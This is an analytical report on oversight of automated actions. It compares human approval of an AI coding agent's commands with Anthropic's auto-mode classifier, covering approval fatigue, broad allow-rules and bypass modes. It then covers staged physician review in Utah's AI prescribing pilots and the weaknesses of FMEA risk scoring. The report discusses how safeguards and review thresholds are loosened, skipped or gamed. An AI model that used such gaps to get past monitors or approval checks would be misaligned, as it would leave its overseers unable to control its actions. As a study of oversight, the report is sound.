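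People also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not explain how the research company chose when to show it. If testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the decline could come from having more of these testers among the late cases, rather than from fatigue.

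The artificial setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had none of their own code to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. It is hard to say how different the 13.6% rate would be in a developer's own project, but even a rate several times higher would be well below 89%.

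The test may also have made the classifier look better than it is. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the misses in March involved a request that seemed to permit the action. The headline figures leave out false alarms, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The false alarm rate in March was low, which eases this concern, but it came from a different test. Anthropic designed the comparison and had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful.

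An independent experiment found a smaller gap between human approval and an automatic check. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent handling everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. Yan's results imply that people approving each action blocked about 60% of the seven, the automatic reviewer about 54%, and the standing rules about 40%. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance.

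Yan's study used a different automatic reviewer from Anthropic's classifier, so it does not contradict the 89%, but it does show that people can do far better than 13.6% under other conditions. Participants had only 18 prompts to read, about purchases and messages whose effects anyone could understand, and they had practised on examples first. Bad requests were also common, and someone who has already refused two has more reason to read the next one than a developer on the sixtieth routine command.

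### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. A model regraded sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. It rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

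Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a lower share in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which is a serious limitation. If the safety system flagged 1,000 sessions in each mode, 63 of the manual sessions and 24 of the auto sessions would contain serious harm. But if it flagged 3,000 auto sessions because it was more sensitive to them, 72 would contain serious harm, more than in the manual group. Readers can't calculate the risk per session without the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode. Both groups also exclude harm that the safety system never flagged.

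Users also chose their own modes, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on critical infrastructure. If developers followed that advice, manual sessions involved more dangerous work, which would raise their share of serious harm even if manual review worked well. Auto sessions may also have run longer, giving the agent more chances to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse. The result gives reason to doubt that auto mode makes things much worse, but it is weak evidence that auto mode cut harm by more than half.

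### How users gave themselves lighter checks

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March post, and 97% according to its August post. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most actions are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. In Anthropic's earlier study, only 0.8% of actions were irreversible.

Claude Code can propose a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. The two decisions differ, because people often reject a plan to improve it rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the same users who approve nearly all commands evidently do read and push back when a request concerns the direction of the work. A plan is also written in ordinary language and comes up once, while users see dozens of commands, many of them hard to interpret.

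Approving a plan cannot replace checks on actions, because the agent may depart from the plan or find something it did not cover. One option for accepting a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so that single decision can determine how closely anyone checks the rest of the task.

Many users had moved themselves to a lighter tier before auto mode became the default. They could tell Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, write an allow-rule that approves commands in advance, or start a session in bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks. Anthropic gives these figures for June 2026:

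| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Created a rule allowing some Bash commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Used bypass mode, or chose "don't ask again" for a Bash command | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% have one allowing interpreters such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Even in the second case, about a quarter of active users had a rule that allowed the agent to run almost anything. A rule allowing Python is broad even though it names only one program, because Python can run whatever code the agent writes.

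These users were judging the risks for themselves, some with a better understanding than others. Someone who allows Python may think the rule is narrow, while someone who turns on bypass mode has seen a warning and accepted responsibility. In a company, though, the person who saves time by skipping the prompts may not be the one harmed if a database is lost. The share of users with allow-rules also grew by about five percentage points every five weeks, so the old default protected fewer people over time.

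In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code cannot make up for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

Wu and colleagues also found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more from person to person than from one activity to another. In a sensible tier system, autonomy would depend more on the risk of the work than on the habits of the person. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because heavy users both see more incidents and approve more requests. The survey is better evidence that these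 habits exist than of how common they are, because the sample was not representative and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the responses, many of them for being completed too fast.

Auto mode undoes some of these choices by suspending rules that would allow arbitrary code. Those commands go to the classifier instead, and the rules are restored when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules stay in force, but they can still allow a destructive option that their author did not foresee. An administrator can prevent this by sending all shell commands to the classifier, which adds some delay. Rules that require a prompt have a similar weakness, since one that covers commands beginning with "git push" will miss a push that the agent words differently.

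Letting users write better rules may not solve the problem either. In Yan's experiment, participants could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. People in this group themselves approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

### The three actions again

The example of the scratch file, the customer email and the ledger entry assumed that an approver catches 80% of errors. The table applies the expected-loss formula with the catch rates from the August experiment instead. The results are only illustrative, because the experiment tested dangerous commands, not emails or accounts.

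| Action | Expected loss with no approval | Prevented at 80% | Prevented at 13.6% | Prevented at 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | $0.60 | $0.48 | $0.08 | $0.53 |
| Send an email to customers | $100 | $80 | $13.60 | $89 |
| Post a ledger entry | $360 | $288 | $49 | $320 |

At $4 per review, a person who catches 13.6% of errors is still worth using for the email and the ledger entry. After 50 prompts, the person catches only 5% of errors, and reviewing the email prevents $5 of loss, just $1 more than the review costs. The classifier does better on all three actions and would be worth using even on the scratch file if a check cost one cent.

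If the classifier has already checked the email and the ledger entry, the remaining expected losses are $11 and about $40. A person who catches 5% of what the classifier missed, as the testers did, would save about 57 cents on the email and $2 on the ledger entry, both less than the $4 cost of the review. A careful reviewer who still caught 80% would save about $9 and $32. On these numbers, a second check by a person is worth paying for only if the person examines the action carefully.

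The 89% would almost certainly be too high for the ledger entry. The classifier looks for destructive or unauthorised actions, and a wrong amount in an entry the user requested is neither. The $4 cost applies only if the reviewer takes time to read. A reflexive click costs only pennies, so it could pass the formula's test even though it catches very little.

### Where a person should still check

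Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Even so, recent releases now start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the December 2026 version of *Choose a permission mode*. The same page recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

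Some customers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode to check each action on live infrastructure by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic selected these accounts, but the exceptions are sensible because they cover actions that are hard to undo and are few enough that someone could consider each one carefully.

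The experiment gives some reason to doubt the advice, because even people early in a session approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, and fewer prompts alone would not fix that. Following the advice can also remove the automatic check. According to Anthropic's documentation, an action that matches a rule requiring a prompt goes to the user and skips the classifier. A company that adds such a rule therefore generally gets only the human check, though it may have expected both. If its developers approve by reflex, the rule could make the action less safe.

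Better prompts might help people catch more. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether the user could recover from the action, which is often unclear from the text of a command. The comparison with plans also supports this idea, since people seem to respond to requests they can understand. Nobody has yet repeated the August experiment with such prompts.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automatic check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But Willison notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Outside tests have also found gaps in the classifier's coverage. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

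Many developers want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Nuro's engineers apply the same idea by using their settings to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it, so neither the classifier nor a tired developer has to decide whether to allow them.

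## AI prescribing in Utah: review that loosens with experience

Utah also combines outright limits with review. The state lets AI systems prescribe only from fixed lists of drugs, and doctors review the prescriptions less closely as each system builds a record.

Prescribing normally requires a licence, so each pilot depends on an agreement in which the state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against one company for up to 12 months at a time. The state's AI office, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates these agreements, and the profession's regulator must also sign them.

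### Renewals and new prescriptions

Doctronic, a health technology company, signed its agreement with Utah in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. The software can renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the steps. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy; otherwise, it refers the case to a physician.

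Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, covers new prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Nolla's software decides more than Doctronic's because no clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug.

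### The drug list and the review schedule

The drug list limits the consequence of a wrong prescription, and the review schedule addresses the unknown error rate at the start of a pilot.

Nolla's list of permitted drugs is very short. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples, all applied to the skin. The software may not prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne treatment that can cause birth defects. It must also turn away or refer minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. The limits on drugs are more dependable than the limits on patients, because the software can always refuse to prescribe isotretinoin but can exclude a pregnant patient only if the patient reports the pregnancy.

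Doctronic's drug list does much less to limit harm. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list has 191 drugs. They include vitamin D and allergy tablets, but also apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug. No pilot may prescribe controlled substances.

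Both review schedules go down the ladder of oversight one rung at a time:

| Check | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of all | First 250 patients under the signed agreement, now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients, with two physicians approving each prescription |
| Later review of all | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, with reviews at least weekly |
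| Later review of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Accounts of Nolla's later stages conflict. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, while the state and the company describe weekly reviews followed by a monthly one. It is also unclear whether the 500 patients include the first 100.

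Besides reaching the case count, Nolla must spend at least four weeks in the first stage and eight in the second before advancing. The company also needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The software must not have missed any "hard stop", a rule that should have blocked a prescription. Doctronic's signed agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often its software agrees with physicians, but sets no thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce gives stricter thresholds than Nolla's for a similar renewal pilot: over 98% agreement in the first 250 requests and over 99% in the next 1,000.

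### What a clean record proves

If a share p of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that n in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Cases without an error | Highest compatible error rate | Matching point in the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | End of Nolla's first stage |
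| 250 | 1.2% | End of Doctronic's first phase |
| 500 | 0.6% | End of Nolla's second stage, if the 500 include the first 100 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | End of Doctronic's second phase, as first agreed |

Whether these rates are low enough depends on the drug list. An error rate of 3% may be tolerable for acne creams, since most mistakes would only cause irritation or delay better treatment. For blood thinners, even 1.2% would be worrying, because it means 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000.

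The formula also shows why the state's change to Doctronic's threshold matters. The original threshold of 250 prescriptions covered all drugs together. If 4% of renewals were for blood thinners, the first 250 would have included about ten of them, and ten cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each medication group before that group can advance. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups match them, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 approved prescriptions in total.

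The change also makes the count harder to game, since a company could have filled the original 250 with easy renewals. Some of that weakness may remain within groups, because the drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, and a good record on one could loosen the review of the other.

These figures hold only if the reviewing physician recognises every error. If the physician recognises only half, the highest compatible error rates double, to about 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500.

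The 95% mark is also looser than a clean record, since it allows five disagreements in 100 prescriptions. A system whose prescriptions physicians would dispute 7% of the time in the long run would still have about a 29% chance of meeting the mark over 100 prescriptions. Some leniency is reasonable, because two dermatologists may prefer different creams for the same patient. But agreement does not prove that a prescription is right. A physician who approves by reflex, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done, raises the agreement rate and so helps the system qualify for lighter review. Requiring two physicians reduces this danger unless they tend to miss the same errors. Planting errors among the prescriptions would show how carefully the physicians were reading.

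Harm may also appear only after the review. If the software mistakes another skin condition for acne, the prescription may look fine to a physician that week, and the error may show only when the cream fails. The delay can be longer with renewals. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

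### What a sample can find

Once a system reaches the sampling stage, the chance that a sample of m prescriptions contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the share of prescriptions that are wrong. If that share is 1%, a sample of 50 contains an error about 40% of the time. The chance that at least one error has turned up reaches 95% after six such samples, which takes six weeks if physicians draw them weekly and six months if monthly. Nolla's first two stages last at least 12 weeks, so a 12-month pilot leaves at most about nine months for sampling.

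Nolla's sample is a percentage, so its size depends on how many prescriptions the system issues. With an error rate of 1% and a 10% sample:

| Prescriptions per month | Expected errors | Prescriptions reviewed | Chance that the sample contains an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 300 | 95% |

In a small pilot, each month's sample therefore provides very little information. A minimum sample size, such as 50 prescriptions a month or all of them if there are fewer, would fix this with little extra work.

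One wrong prescription in a sample of 50 also leaves the error rate uncertain. It is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 11%, so the sensible response is to review many more prescriptions. Whatever the sample shows, nobody reviews the other 90% of prescriptions unless something draws attention to them. Sampling therefore mainly protects future patients, by revealing that a system makes too many mistakes.

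Physicians must also review every Nolla case that involves a side effect or a referral to a doctor. This adds the cases most likely to contain errors, but only if the patient or the software has already flagged a possible problem.

### What brings closer review back

Nolla must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach to the state within 24 hours. The system then stops prescribing autonomously, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The state can also end any pilot at any time.

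Doctronic's signed agreement has no such automatic return. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The company must report any harmful outcome it "becomes aware" of, so the requirement doesn't cover errors that nobody notices.

The events that return Nolla to full review are also conspicuous. A gradual rise in poor prescriptions might not trigger any of them, although the monthly reports on physician agreement could reveal it. Doctronic's proposal includes regular software updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training, but no rule that the case count restarts after a major change. The first 250 renewals might therefore provide little evidence about the version that later works with less review.

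### Who reports the results

The companies produce most of the data. Doctronic's monthly reports must state how many renewals were accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, any complaints, and observations from the company's in-house physicians. If those physicians also do the reviews, their employer benefits when they agree with the software. The state says it verifies the key figures and that outside auditors and academic health organisations examine records of the decisions. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back.

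About three months after Doctronic's launch, the state published an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still approving every renewal, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where its software and physicians disagreed. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

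The update doesn't give the number of renewals, so readers cannot tell how reassuring the absence of serious incidents is. Zero incidents in 50 renewals would be compatible with a rate of almost 6%, while zero in 5,000 would be compatible with a rate of only 0.06%.

The companies' earlier results are encouraging but indirect. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. Doctronic's proposal describes a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote that study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing medicines for chronic conditions.

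### The case for the pilots and the objections

Supporters mainly argue that AI prescribing improves access to care. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers every reason people miss their medicines, not just difficulty getting a renewal. Still, requiring a doctor to approve each renewal costs money, and it can hurt patients whose renewals are wrongly delayed.

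Prices are also low. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore, puts a Doctronic renewal at $4, compared with $39 for one of the company's video visits. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month. Nolla's short drug list strengthens the case for its pilot, because an error with those drugs is unlikely to do lasting damage.

The strongest opposition came from the doctors and physician assistants on the state's licensing board. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment.

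The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it does little to justify the later phases, in which renewals will reach pharmacies before a doctor sees them. The state also invited the board to examine the data, and a working group of board members now meets regularly with the AI office.

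Doctronic answers the second objection by saying that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, it would be fairer to compare the software with ordinary refills than with a careful consultation. But the pilot measures whether physicians agree with the software. It would need a comparison group to show whether patients do better or worse than they would have otherwise.

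Drug Topics (2026), a magazine for pharmacists, objects more specifically that the software cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, which treats high blood pressure. A physician reviewing the case remotely cannot measure it either. The software and the physician may agree because both lack this information, and their agreement would still count towards lighter review. A pharmacist could take a reading and can refer any AI renewal to a physician, but the pilot does not require pharmacists to check.

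Access to medical records would help with part of this problem. In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make such access a condition of the pilot, weighing the benefits against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah replies to such concerns that its agreements affect only state law and leave the FDA's authority intact, but this does not settle whether the system needs that review. The federal exemption for software that a clinician can check seems unlikely to apply, because in Nolla's later stages prescriptions go out before any clinician has seen them.

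## Scoring detection in failure mode and effects analysis

Doctors in the Utah pilots can only respond to errors that somebody notices, and nobody there rates how likely an error is to be noticed. Engineers have rated this for decades using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product or process could fail, then scores how hard each failure would be to detect, how serious it would be, and how common it would be. Reliability engineers developed the method in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military systems. It later spread to car manufacturing and, from the early 1990s, to hospitals.

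### Three ratings and their product

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps. A team draws a flowchart of the process and lists what could go wrong at each step, with causes and effects. It then rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, occurrence and detection. A higher detection rating means the failure is more likely to go unnoticed, and a 10 means it almost certainly will. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000, and generally deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

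Users define detection differently. Wheeler's *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) explains that in car design it is the chance of catching a fault before production begins. Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014) defines it as how easy a defect is to spot when it occurs. In the formula for expected loss, the first definition resembles the approver's catch rate r, and the second resembles d, the chance that someone notices an error later. A team that confuses them could credit a design review with catching faults that appear only on the road.

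The product can also put failures in the wrong order. Here are two hypothetical faults in a car:

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Trim rattles | 2 | 5 | 8 | 80 |

The rattle gets twice the priority of the brake failure. Replacing the ratings with quantities shows how wrong this could be. On an occurrence scale from the consultancy Quality-One, the brake failure's 2 means 0.1 failures per thousand vehicles and the rattle's 5 means 2 per thousand. If checks miss 5% of the brake faults and 70% of the rattles, and a missed brake fault costs $10 million and a missed rattle $50, the expected loss from missed faults is $50 per vehicle for the brakes and 7 cents for the rattle.

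The older automotive rules guarded against this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number, according to Quality Digest (2020). That rule would cover the brake failure but not failures with a severity of 8 or less.

### Why multiplying ranks goes wrong

Multiplying the ratings is a mistake because they are ranks, unlike the three numbers multiplied in the dollar calculation. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. On Quality-One's occurrence scale, moving from 1 to 2 means about ten times as many failures, while moving from 9 to 10 means about twice as many. The highest failure rate on the scale is at least 10,000 times the lowest, but the highest rating is only 10 times the lowest.

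Adding the ratings, as the medical software table in effect does with its two axes, would still wrongly rank the rattle higher, by 15 to 14. Addition gives a step of severity the same weight as a step of detection, but in this example a step of severity matters far more.

Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. The product of three whole numbers from 1 to 10 cannot have a prime factor larger than 7, so 11 and its multiples, for example, cannot occur. The highest value is 1,000, and the next are 900, 810 and 800. These gaps would not matter if people used the numbers only to rank failures, but they make it meaningless to say that one failure is 100 points worse than another.

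Ties are a more practical problem, because the 1,000 possible sets of ratings produce only those 120 values. Wheeler examines the 15 sets that give a risk priority number of 360, which is higher than the number for 862 other sets. One describes a safety hazard that occurs without warning in about a third of vehicles, with a fairly good chance of detection during design. Another describes poor fit and finish in about a third of vehicles, with no chance of detection during design.

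Small disagreements between raters can also change the product by very different amounts. Shebl and colleagues point out that raising severity by one point adds 64 if the other two ratings are both 8, but only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

Wheeler recommends writing the ratings side by side instead of multiplying them. With five levels for each rating, severity 4, occurrence 1 and detection 1 become 411. Sorting the codes orders failures by severity, then occurrence, then detection, which gives each of the 125 combinations its own place without arithmetic on ranks. But this gives severity too much weight. A failure coded 355, which happens constantly and which nobody can detect, would rank below a rare, obvious failure coded 411.

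Engineers who commented on Wheeler's article defended the method on practical grounds. One sorts failures into three classes by severity and uses the risk priority number only within each class. Another called the number an aid to engineering judgement, and a third thought that arguments about scoring distract teams from describing their failures and controls properly. Wheeler partly agrees, accepting that before production, when no data exist, an FMEA "beats the alternative of doing nothing". These are good reasons to do an FMEA, but they don't justify using the risk priority number to choose which failures get attention.

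### When a risk matrix does worse than chance

Dropping the detection rating leaves a table of frequency and severity, usually called a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because it gives very different risks the same rating. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Eight to Late (2009) explains in a walk-through of the proof that these reversals can happen even when frequency and severity are unrelated, and that they become more common when severe events are rarer than mild ones.

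For example, suppose a small matrix divides chance at 50% and loss at $50,000. Risks above both thresholds are high, risks below both are low, and the rest are medium.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $65,000 | $6,500 | Medium |
| B | 35% | $40,000 | $14,000 | Low |
| C | 65% | $10,000 | $6,500 | Medium |

Risk B has more than twice the expected loss of the others but gets the lowest rating. In this example, the loss falls by $1,000 for each percentage point that the probability rises. Whenever risks follow this pattern, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one. Anyone using the matrix to choose between a medium risk and a low one would always choose wrongly, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

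In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when frequency and severity rise together, but warns that the opposite relationship may be common in practice. It is probably common for AI agents too, since their everyday mistakes mostly do little harm, and disasters such as a deleted production database are rare.

Julian Talbot (2018), who defends risk matrices, concedes that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. Training would not help here, because every rating in the example is accurate. A better defence is that the worst mistakes involve risks of broadly similar size. The same matrix would still correctly rank a 90% chance of losing $90,000 above all three risks. A matrix can therefore be used for a rough first sort, but not to rank the cases in the middle.

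### Two hospital teams and one process

All this assumes that competent people would give the same failure similar ratings. To test this, Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams at a London hospital trust separately analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. Staff have to monitor blood levels of these antibiotics, partly because wrong doses can damage the kidneys.

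Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams started and ended at the same points in the process, used ten-point scales and decided their ratings by consensus. The facilitator explained the steps and recorded the results but did not join the discussion.

The teams drew similar flowcharts, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and the teams gave none of those the same risk priority number.

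| Measure | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest risk priority numbers | 12 and 168 | 32 and 576 |
| Total for the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Total for all 50 failures | 3,589 | 11,585 |
| The same total without the detection rating | 1,238 | 2,056 |
| Failures scoring 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

The teams' lists of the five worst failures had none in common. Both teams scored the failure to tell the nurse about a new prescription, but team 1 gave it 14 and team 2 gave it 210. With a cut-off of 200, team 1 would have had nothing to fix.

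Detection contributed more to the gap than the other two ratings combined. Team 2's total was 3.2 times team 1's, but only 1.7 times when Shebl left detection out. Dividing each team's total by its total without detection gives a weighted average detection rating of about 2.9 for team 1 and 5.6 for team 2. On the shared failures, the teams' detection and severity ratings differed significantly, while the difference in occurrence was just short of significant. This makes sense, because staff see how often some things go wrong but don't see the errors that nobody finds.

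The experiment involved only two teams and one process. Team 1 included two microbiologists and a laboratory manager, while four of team 2's seven members were pharmacists, so some of the disagreement may reflect their different expertise. That is still a problem for the method, because a hospital would convene only one team and would not know what another would have found. Shebl also had to match some failures that the teams had described at different levels of detail, so the count of 17 is approximate.

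Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that individual scores also differed considerably within a team, and that different procedures for combining them produced different priorities. They favour discussing scores until the team agrees, because discussion brings out the reasons for the differences. Shebl's teams did this, but the teams still disagreed with each other.

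Shebl and colleagues later compared the teams' work with 22 reports of incidents involving the two drugs over three years. Nine were of types the teams had not listed, including seven missed doses. The teams had also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The reports are a poor test of these frequency estimates because they include only errors that someone noticed and chose to report. For the same reason, they can't show which team rated detection more accurately.

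FMEA also takes a lot of staff time. The same researchers estimated 96 hours for a hospital FMEA, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings, according to Westgard (2012) in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*. Shebl's participants valued the chance to examine a process together, and the shared flowchart was the most repeatable part of their work. The evidence supports using FMEA to find possible failures, preferably with incident records and more than one team, but not for ranking them by one team's scores.

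### Cut-offs and the temptation to lower a rating

Many organisations act only on failures above a fixed risk priority number. If the cut-off is 100, a failure rated 6 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 3 for detection scores 108 and needs action. Changing the detection rating to 2 lowers the score to 72, so the failure no longer needs action. Detection is the easiest of the three ratings to bias because no record exists of the faults that nobody detected, whereas everyone may agree that a fault would injure someone, and warranty claims may show how often it happens.

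The Automotive Industry Action Group's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), a manual for suppliers to Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, suggested that teams not use the risk priority number as their main measure of risk, and did not recommend thresholds for it. A threshold can do harm even when everyone scores honestly. In an example from Quality Magazine, a failure that could injure someone falls below some companies' cut-offs because it is unlikely and the design controls are excellent.

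Hospitals kept using cut-offs anyway. *Application of failure mode and effect analysis* (Li, He and Wang, 2017) describes a team that used FMEA to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. The team treated scores of 100 or more as high priority, then compared the scores before and after its changes. A lower score might mean that the process was safer, or that people rated their own improvements generously. The infection rate is a better test because it doesn't depend on the team's opinion.

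There is little documented evidence that teams deliberately lower detection ratings. A training page from Six Sigma Kaizen asserts, without data, that teams learn to choose ratings that produce acceptable scores, including by overstating how well they can detect a failure. *The reduction of irregularities in the use of "process FMEA"* (2010) examined ten FMEAs from each of seven main suppliers to a European carmaker and found irregularities in how the suppliers had developed them. Irregularities can also come from poor training or lack of time, so the finding does not establish that teams lowered ratings deliberately.

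A cluster of scores just below the cut-off would not prove that a team had manipulated its ratings, because the possible scores are unevenly spaced. Of the 1,000 combinations of ratings, 21 give exactly 90 and none gives any number from 91 to 95, so scores based on honest ratings cluster too. Old versions of the worksheets would be better evidence. If scores moved from just above the cut-off to just below it because the detection rating fell, and nobody had added a test or an inspection, the team would need to explain the lower rating.

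### The 2019 priority table

In June 2019, AIAG (2019) and its German counterpart, the VDA, announced a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a table of action priorities. Teams still give the same three ratings, but they look up the combination instead of multiplying. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains that the table assigns each combination one of three priorities:

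| Priority | What the team does |
|---|---|
| High | Must find a way to improve prevention or detection, or document why the existing controls are adequate |
| Medium | Should do the same |
| Low | May improve the controls |

The table gives severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. Quality Digest compares two failures that both had a risk priority number of 240, the product of their three ratings under the old method. One is deadly, common and usually caught before shipment (severity 10, occurrence 8, detection 3). The other is a minor annoyance that is just as common and almost never caught (3, 8 and 10). A table that weighs severity first can separate them.

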